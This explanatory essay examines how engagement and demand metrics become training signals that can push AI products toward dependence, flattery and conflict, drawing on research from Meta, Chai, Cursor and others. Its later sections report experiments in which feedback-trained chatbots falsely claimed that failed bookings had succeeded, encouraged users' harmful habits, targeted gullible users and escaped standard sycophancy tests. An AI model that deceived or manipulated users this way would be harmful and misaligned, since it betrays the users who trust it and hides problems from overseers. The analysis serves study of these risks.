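# Engagement and demand metrics as training signals: how AI products come to produce dependence and conflict

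## How usage figures become training signals

A company that runs a chatbot can record whether each person who used it today comes back tomorrow. Suppose the company gives the chatbot one point for each user who returns. The score is somewhat related to how helpful the chatbot is, since a tenant who got a sound answer about a lease may well come back with another question. But the chatbot gets the same point if the tenant comes back because the first answer left out half of what mattered, because they enjoyed the chatbot's flattery, or because they now find it difficult to write to the landlord without it.

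Engagement metrics, such as return visits, session length, replies and emoji reactions, measure how much people interact with a product. Demand metrics, such as search queries, bookings, subscriptions and tokens (the fragments of text that AI providers count to meter use), measure how much of a service people consume or buy. Businesses have long watched such metrics. These figures become a problem when developers also use them to train an AI system or to choose which version to release, because the system can then score well by making people need it more or by provoking arguments, without doing them any good.

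In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list next-day return among the signals on which a developer could train a chatbot, although they chose heart reactions for their own work at Meta and cautioned that retention can be much harder to model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and takes a return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But a return is good evidence of usefulness only if people rarely come back for other reasons.

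### What the counts measure

The usual figures for feeds are actions on single items and the number of people who use the feed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest, uses rates of saves, close-ups and downloads, along with counts of daily, weekly and monthly active users. TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommendation algorithms.

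Retention is the share of users who are still active a stated number of days after first use, and the figure depends on how those days are counted. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chat assistant for sports data, counts people who return exactly seven days after their first active day. Han and colleagues count people who are active at any time between days 8 and 14. Someone who comes back on days 6 and 8 counts as retained only under the second definition.

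For companion and character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give exact formulas for two measures that Meta uses. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test window (days, say) in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all:

depth = (sum of all users' engagement) ÷ (number of users with any engagement)

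Depth can be misleading on its own because it is averaged over current users, so it can rise when people leave. If five users chat for 60 minutes a week and five chat for 10, depth is 35 minutes. If a new version drives away the five light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 60. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report the two together, as Nie and colleagues do.

In coding tools, a programmer's choice to accept or ignore a suggestion gives the same kind of feedback as a reaction button, and these tools also have retention figures. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, reports that OpenAI tracks hourly retention when it looks for faults in its coding agent Codex.

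Money only partly explains why companies came to treat engagement as good in itself. *The Politics of Engagement in Platform Governance* (Lewis and Christin, 2024) traces the idea to Facebook's early leaders, who combined a Silicon Valley belief that bigger networks are stronger, the advertising industry's interest in emotional investment, and an academic ideal of civic participation. Rising engagement could therefore look like a sign of a healthy community as well as a healthy business.

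### The systems that learn from them

A recommender system selects and orders the items in a feed, a page of search results or a row of videos. In the traditional design that Moehring and colleagues describe, the system predicts how likely a given user is to click, comment on or share each candidate item, multiplies every prediction by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

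Items with higher scores go nearer the top. The company chooses the weights, which determine what kind of behaviour the feed rewards. Facebook's weights for replies and reactions are the best-known case.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from large amounts of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces different outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-reward ones more likely.

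Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example from Cursor, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

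0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also allows for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The model that came out of this training makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept those it makes at a 28% higher rate.

So a reward built from user reactions need not make a product more intrusive. Here, the penalty for rejections prevents that. If each acceptance earned a point and rejections lost none, showing something could never score worse than showing nothing, and training would push the editor towards interrupting all the time.

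Signals from real users often arrive too rarely or too late to score every output. Han and colleagues report, for example, that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. In these cases, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating or reaction an output would get, and use the prediction as the reward.

The model does not learn during an A/B test. The company gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Randomisation makes the comparison fair. *Sports Agent*, by contrast, compares users in July 2026 with users in October 2026, and reports that seven-day retention was 2.39 times as high after an upgrade. The sporting calendar differs between those months, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the upgrade.

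### Four routes from a count to a changed system

A usage figure can shape a system at four points, from individual training examples to its developers' plans.

| Route | What the company measures | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Label in training data | Whether a user clicked, accepted or liked a particular output | The examples from which the system learns |
| Target of a reward model | The predicted chance that a user will react or continue | The system's behaviour, through reinforcement learning |
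| Test that decides which version ships | The difference in use between random groups of users | The version that everyone gets |
| Goal for a product team | Total use over a quarter or a year | What people choose to build, test and drop |

A label is the answer attached to a training example. Cursor labels every suggestion a user sees as accepted or rejected, and the tool handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues need only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. But someone has to decide beforehand what each behaviour means, and if they count any comment as a success, furious comments will be recorded as successes too.

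A reward model predicts how users would react to a response, and the system learns from those predictions instead of directly from what users did. Developers can therefore train on any number of responses that no user ever saw. Nie and colleagues experimented with predicting whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, and both Meta and Chai, a maker of companion chatbots, have trained on predictions of this general kind. Errors in these predictions can add to an existing problem, which is that a user's reaction may be a poor guide to whether they benefited.

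A/B tests are a cruder training signal. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares them to evolution, because engineers make changes for many reasons and only the changes that retain users survive, even if nobody meant to train for retention. The essay concedes that the pressure is weak, since each proposed update yields a single bit of information (ship or don't ship), and doubts that such tests had done much to shape model behaviour by the time of writing. That estimate seems right for a single update but too low when a company tests several candidates and releases the winner. Picking the best of eight provides three bits, and companies repeat the exercise many times a year. The argument is theoretical, but OpenAI did run A/B tests on the over-agreeable GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

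Short tests can also miss slow effects. Meta's tests run for a week, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. That is long enough to detect a change in how often people open an app, but a slow loss of skill would hardly show up, and if it did, it might look like a gain in usage. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep some users out of design changes for 12 months or more so that slower effects can appear.

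Usage figures can shape a product through the goals set for its team, even if no algorithm uses them. Product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, according to *Better Feeds*, and they choose projects accordingly. In 2019, Benedict Gomes, then Google's head of search, and several colleagues argued by email over a company goal of raising commercial queries by 2% that year. The emails, headed *Getting ridiculous*, became an exhibit in the 2023 antitrust trial. Shashi Thakur, one of the colleagues, pointed out that better search can mean fewer searches, and concluded that "we cannot finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". When Nick Fox proposed not counting improvements that reduce queries, Thakur replied that it was the same product and the same user.

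AI companies set similar goals. OpenAI aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information put weekly users at 910 million in early 2026 and noted that growth had slowed after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder than its predecessor. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered with later updates that made the model warmer. This is the company's own explanation, and other things also changed over those months. Still, a team that believes it and has a user target to meet has a reason to make its models warmer.

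Each of these counts is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People then work on whatever moves the number, even if it has no connection with what the number stood for.

In a draft email quoted in The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), Gomes wrote that his team could easily raise queries in the short term by turning off spell correction, since people who mistype would have to search again. The query count would not have shown whether search had been sabotaged or improved. Gomes was describing a temptation, and according to Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse*, he testified that he did not think Google would go that far.

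### Contestation, over-service and dependence

Contestation is any dispute, among users or between a user and a system, that a metric counts as activity. Moehring and colleagues class comments as an ambiguous signal because people comment both on things they like and on things they can't stand. Chat assistants have the same problem. *Sports Agent* treats sessions with three or more questions as a sign of conversational depth, but a user might ask three times because the first two answers were wrong.

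Over-service means giving more help, praise or contact than the user needs. A mild example is a chatbot that fully answers a question and then proposes three more. The LessWrong essay lists this among the ways a model could keep users without helping them. It also lists agreeing with whatever the user believes, a form of sycophancy, which means flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

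Capability loss, which some writers call "amputation", is a decline in what users can do or judge without the product. It can lead to dependence, which is reliance that grows because the product has weakened the user's alternatives or created a need. A chatbot that takes the place of a lonely person's friends can also create dependence, without weakening any skill.

Ordinary reliance is different, and it describes most use of most tools. People rely on dictionaries and washing machines and are no worse for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection (Askell and Carlsmith, *Claude's Constitution*). Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and giving it to them is fine. It may not be fine if they have said they want to become a better programmer.

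This test and the causal definition of dependence usually agree, but not always. A driver who can no longer read a map has lost a capability but may be happy with that, and it is then hard to see who has a complaint. But if a product has changed what its user wants (a preference shift), the user's later approval is partly a result of that change and is weaker evidence than it seems. So it helps to ask both how the product changed the person's alternatives and whether the person, thinking clearly, minds.

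Usage figures don't show whether heavy use harms people or whether a particular user has become dependent. Heavy use is still a reason to look closer. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT, including a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Two programmers may also each accept forty suggestions a day, one to save time and the other because they can no longer manage without them. Someone would have to watch both work with the tool switched off to tell which is which.

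## Why maximising use can part from serving the user

People may use a product more because it has become more useful to them. Use can also rise because people act against their own considered wishes, because the product has changed what they want or can do, or because they can't tell good service from bad. These causes need different remedies. For example, a reminder to take a break won't help a tenant who can't tell that a chatbot's legal advice is wrong. If someone stays up using a product even though they know they should be asleep, better information won't help them.

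### Acting against one's own considered wishes

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare an online platform to the host of a party whose guests have just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips and want more, or they may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. In their model the platform means well, as the host does, so greed is not part of the explanation. The platform has trouble serving its users because it can observe how much they consume but not whether they are glad of it.

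Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which share one stream of posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self has a probability *p* of continuing to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive self doesn't continue, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how hard it will be to stop.

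The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each worth *v* − *W*. After that, the user is stuck until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of them a pure loss of *W*. Adding the two stretches together gives

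net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. The table shows this for *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
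| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see sessions lengthen steadily up to six items, and then the user would quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove more generally that if only moreishness changes, the level that makes sessions longest always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

More use does mean more welfare when it comes from better content. If *p* stays at zero while *v* and *q* rise, sessions get longer and users get more out of them. A platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether this is happening or it is moving down the table.

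The two effects often occur together, because content that is hard to put down can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with everything else as before. The user is then best off at a *p* of about 0.29, with sessions of 2.4 items and a net value of about 4.2. Session length peaks at a *p* of about 0.85, with 7.7 items and a net value of zero. Some pursuit of engagement therefore helps this user if the platform stops early enough, but its engagement figures wouldn't show when to stop, because sessions keep getting longer well past the point that is best for the user.

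Use and welfare can diverge even when users aren't impulsive. The longest sessions can come from content that holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over five messages is another example. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement is a good guide to welfare if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. These conditions seem more plausible for a reference tool than for a video feed or a companion chatbot.

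The model also implies that some engagement metrics are more trustworthy than others. Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, a fall in visitors is a warning even if those who still come stay longer. This supports Meta's practice of reporting breadth alongside depth. Visits can mislead too, because a video that a friend shares through another app reaches people who never decided to open this one.

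This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, which not everyone would accept. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that something like this happens in practice. People who were induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

### Systems that change the people they serve

The users in that model have fixed tastes, but real users learn, forget, and pick up new interests and fears, partly because of what a product shows them. A system trained on future use can therefore raise its score by changing the user.

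Suppose that at each step *t* the system takes an action *a*ₜ, such as giving an answer or recommending a video. Write *θ*ₜ for the user's state at that moment, meaning what they want, believe and can do. Training then tries to maximise the expected sum of future interactions:

J = E[ *r*(*a*₀, *θ*₀) + *r*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + … + *r*(*a*_{H−1}, *θ*_{H−1}) ]

Here *r* is the reward for one step, such as a click or a return visit, and *H* is the planning horizon, the number of steps counted in the score. The user's next state depends partly on what the system does now. If *H* is 1, this doesn't affect the score, because the sum ends before the new state matters. With a longer horizon, an action that brings little reward now can still raise the score by changing *θ*.

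In an invented example of this effect, one assistant solves each task for its user, who returns the following week with probability 0.9. Another assistant teaches its user to do the task, perhaps because it follows an instruction to ask questions instead of giving long answers, like the one in *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on deskilling. This user returns with probability 0.6. If users who miss a week never come back, the expected number of sessions per user is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for the first assistant and 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 for the second.

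| Horizon | Expected sessions if it solves | Expected sessions if it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 weeks | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 weeks | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

If training counts use over only one week, teaching and solving score equally. With no time limit, solving scores four times as high. The user who was taught may be much better off, since they can now do the task alone for years, but the metric doesn't count that benefit. Training can produce this result without anyone intending it and without any concept of dependence.

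The result depends on the return rates, though. If teaching led people to take on harder projects and they came back with probability 0.95, the expected number of sessions would be 20 and training would favour teaching. Separately, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) warns that people may lose skills when AI solves their tasks. This could happen even if training did not reward the AI for keeping users. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which AI help raises performance at first but later leaves it lower than it would have been without AI, because people who rely on the help practise differently.

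People's wants can change, as well as their abilities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. Over two steps, the loss and the gain cancel out. Over three or more, the best-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. This calculation scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, and recommenders that learn from a running total of clicks do much the same.

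The numbers alone don't show that anything bad has happened to Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same payoffs can make the influence look welcome. Someone who hates their first violin lessons and comes to love playing would have a similar record. So a preference shift is not harmful in itself. Bob's case is objectionable because he would have refused the change beforehand and had no say in it, and an engagement count measures neither of these things.

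Researchers have mostly used simulations with invented users to study whether a learning algorithm would actually find such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to describe a recommender manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They count a system as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is useful because it distinguishes influence that training has rewarded from incidental influence.

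Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based loosely on research into polarisation, the simulation also assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

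The recommender learned to exploit the rule. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users and left the centrist alone, since the rule gave it no way to gain from influencing them. This strategy can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles loses about 2.4 clicks, because each has a 10% chance of being clicked instead of 40%. If those articles drive the user to the ceiling, the last 15 articles bring in about 11 clicks instead of 6.

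Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and it earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the algorithm kept arriving at the manipulative policy when a more innocent one would have done about as well. But it also suggests that a company might avoid tampering without giving up much reward, at least in a world as simple as this one. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a weakness in people if one exists. It can't show how large any such weakness is in real readers, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the weakness into the simulation.

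*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also uses simulation, to compare a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise engagement over the long run. The simulated users adapt their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer. Some tastes make users more predictable, and a recommender can get more engagement from predictable users. The team scored both recommenders by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

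| Yardstick | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Value by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Value by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system did best on engagement but worst on both other measures, because it had shifted users' tastes towards ones that were easy to serve. The short-sighted system shifted them in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and that in 2022 nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

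Keeping horizons short removes the reward for patient manipulation, but influence that works at once, such as an alarming headline, still scores well. A short horizon is also harder to enforce than it looks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing the people or data they will face next, a change it calls auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to do this can stay hidden from a learner that never sees the later benefits. The paper investigates what could make a hidden incentive start to affect the learner's behaviour.

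In one of their tests, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating takes away half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. A learner whose training counts only the current step should never cooperate, and a simple one almost never did. The team then trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation then often spread, even though each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, probably because learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefits when the selection took place. A second test, with a prediction task, showed the same pattern.

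Cooperation could do harm in a product, because the investment could be a change in the user. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always raises interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less. Selection among 20 competing recommenders made predictions more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. A recommender can thus become more accurate by losing the users it predicts poorly.

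The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence that a stronger one will behave well. The team proposed repeatedly moving learners between separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two small tests but failed in the news recommender.

A/B tests select between versions in much the same way, so they could also bring out a hidden incentive to change users. But a toy environment can't show how strong the effect would be with a handful of releases a year.

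Planning over a long horizon can also benefit users. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who return less and less, and eventually leave, when recommendations regularly give them too little. Serving these users well therefore helps a system that plans far ahead to maximise use, while a short-sighted system may pursue quick clicks and lose the users. Whether a system that plans ahead improves its service or changes its users depends on which is easier.

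### Quality that users cannot see

People with steady tastes and perfect self-control can still reward the wrong thing, because they often have to choose before they know what they are getting. Suppose an accurate headline draws five clicks from every hundred readers and satisfies all five, while an exaggerated one draws twelve and satisfies three. A feed that ranks by clicks will promote the exaggerated one. The readers made no mistake given what they could see, but the feed recorded their clicks before they had read the article.

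It doesn't follow that ranking by engagement rewards only tricks. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a contest between creators who can attract users with quality, which is expensive, or with gaming tricks such as clickbait and outrage, which are cheap. Both raise engagement. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they walk away from anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else. In one version,

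value to the user = quality − tricks/*t* + *α*

where *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks and *α* is the value of content that a creator has put no effort into. If *t* is 2 and *α* is 1, a creator can use two units of tricks with no quality at all and still keep the user. Six units need two units of quality to make up for them, and ten units need four. Creators who want to win the ranking therefore raise both together, and the most sensational content also tends to be the best made.

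Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This test is less convincing than the mathematical argument, both because the correlation is weak and because people may like a tweet for its anger, which makes likes a doubtful measure of quality.

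Users can end up worse off even when competition improves the content. If all users are alike and tricks take creators no effort, creators keep adding them until the user is barely willing to stay. The tricks then cancel the whole benefit of the better content, and the user's net gain is zero. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to make any effort, so the user gets the plain content, worth 1 in the example above.

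This result changes when users differ. With two types of user, engagement ranking leaves users better off than random recommendations in some cases where the types have fairly similar tolerance for tricks, and worse off in some cases where they are further apart. If users vary enough, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators who each aim at a narrow group invest little in quality. This gives a company a selfish reason to look beyond engagement, if it can measure quality.

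Users in this model can judge both quality and tricks before they consume anything, which forces creators to offer some quality. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users often can't. If users discover the tricks only afterwards, a creator can get clicks without offering quality, at least until users learn to avoid the source.

Clickbait usually disappoints its readers within a minute, so they can learn to avoid it. But someone who asks a chatbot about a lease may never find out what the answer left out. A system trained on usage could therefore create demand for more help without the user noticing.

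## What happens when chatbots are trained on user reactions

Companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users since at least 2023, and a few have published the results. This training makes the chosen reaction more common, but the side effects depend heavily on which reaction the company chose. For example, a chatbot that Meta trained to collect heart reactions began saying goodbye too often, although one would expect a product built to hold people's attention to prolong conversations.

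### Replies that keep people writing

Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these conversations more engaging without paying anyone to rate them. Instead, the company counted a response as good if the user kept writing after it.

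Number the chatbot's responses in a conversation from 1 to *T*, and let *K* be the number of further messages a user must send for a response to count as good. The label for response *i* is then

label = 1 if *T* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise

With *K* = 1, only the last response in each conversation counts as bad. With *K* = 2, a conversation of ten responses yields eight good examples and two bad ones.

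Labeling a response by whether the user continues the conversation ignores why users stop. The chatbot's last response counts as a failure whether the user left because it cheered them up or because it disgusted them. Some of this error averages out over millions of conversations, because people also stop for reasons unrelated to the response, such as their bus arriving. But if comforting responses consistently lead people to end the conversation, a reward model can learn to score those responses lower.

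Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels. For each user message, the chatbot then wrote several candidate responses (four by default), and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-*N* selection, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. It's a mild form of optimisation, since the app can only send responses the chatbot might have written anyway.

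The effects were still large. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention after thirty days rose by more than 30%. The retention gain is relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have stayed until day 30, about 13 now did. Irvine and colleagues present the longer conversations as the cause of the better retention, but the retention figure comes from a test in which conversations grew by only 16.8%. That test compared three versions of the label, each with its own group of new users.

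| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on the label for long conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training the chatbot to avoid responses that users wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. This fits the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which session length is a worse guide to what people value than their decision to come back. It also suggests that even a company that cares only about retention has some reason to pay attention to complaints.

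Larger companies can probably use this training to lengthen conversations further. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times the size added only 5. The examples come from users, so a company with more users can find out faster what keeps them talking.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for a new response, star ratings and retention, but not user welfare. They reasoned that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often. This is likely true, but people can also be captivated by things that do them no good. The star ratings came closest to asking users for their judgment, but 84% of them were the maximum four stars, so they contained little information.

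### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users because training a chatbot to exploit real people would be hard to justify. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10.

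In each round of training, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to make responses like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and responses like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. Then they collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

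| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
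| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction was thinking of selling medicines from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

The advice setting comes closest to a system that changes its user. The simulated users were undecided about a risky choice. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could earn a better rating by influencing what they did between messages. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the risk.

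Most people would not respond well to a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with a mixed group of users. Some were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

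Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose that an encouraging response raises the rating by 3 points with a gullible user and lowers it by 5 with anyone else. If the chatbot encourages everybody, the average rating changes by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84

If the chatbot encourages only the gullible users, the average rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The strategy raises the average only when it is targeted this way, and the rise is so small that a company watching overall satisfaction would see nothing odd.

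The chatbot could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with notes on the user's history and character, much like the memory feature in some commercial products. Williams and colleagues wondered whether words like "gullible" made the task too easy, so they tried other cues, such as favourite colour, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. When gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to encourage the people who liked red. When nothing at the start distinguished the groups, it had to rely on what users wrote during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

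Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The team ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the second checks whether it judges a poem or an argument more kindly when the user claims to like it. Scores often didn't change even when every simulated user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% had, the trained model scored the same as the original.

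These results make sense if the harmful behaviour depends on cues that quiz questions don't contain, such as notes describing a lonely user who trusts the chatbot completely. To find the problem, someone would have to examine conversations like those used in training, and usually only the developer has them.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the stated goal was to keep a man with a methamphetamine addiction coming back to therapy, although the training had not rewarded return visits. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot had a plan.

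How much this tells us about real products depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues told the rating model how to behave, and no one knows what share of real people would reward a chatbot for the same things. Parts of the set-up are also plainly artificial, since the booking tool failed every time and risky choices in the advice setting turned out well. The team acknowledges this and says it aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. That claim seems fair, and the 2% result supports it, because it means the behaviour can emerge even if most users don't resemble the simulated ones.

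The experiment is also less informative about slow manipulation because its conversations lasted only one or two turns. The team tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They found similar behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable, and better training methods would presumably produce manipulative strategies more easily.

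Williams and colleagues note that, when they were writing, the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from Chai and Replika, which were among the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. They think Chai's training could have produced the behaviour in the published screenshots. But they also mention a similar case at a company that had not disclosed how it trains its chatbots, and a handful of news reports is not enough to separate the effect of training from the other things that make companion apps risky.

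### Filtering out harmful conversations

A company might try to keep the benefits of user feedback by filtering out the bad examples. If a user gives a thumbs up to advice about hiding a theft, anyone else who reads the conversation can see that a chatbot shouldn't learn from it. Williams and colleagues tested this idea by using GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation, which it could exclude before training.

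The team tried four versions of the filter. In three of them, the judge received a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, or a five-point scale on which any score above 2 led to a veto. In the fourth, the team used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

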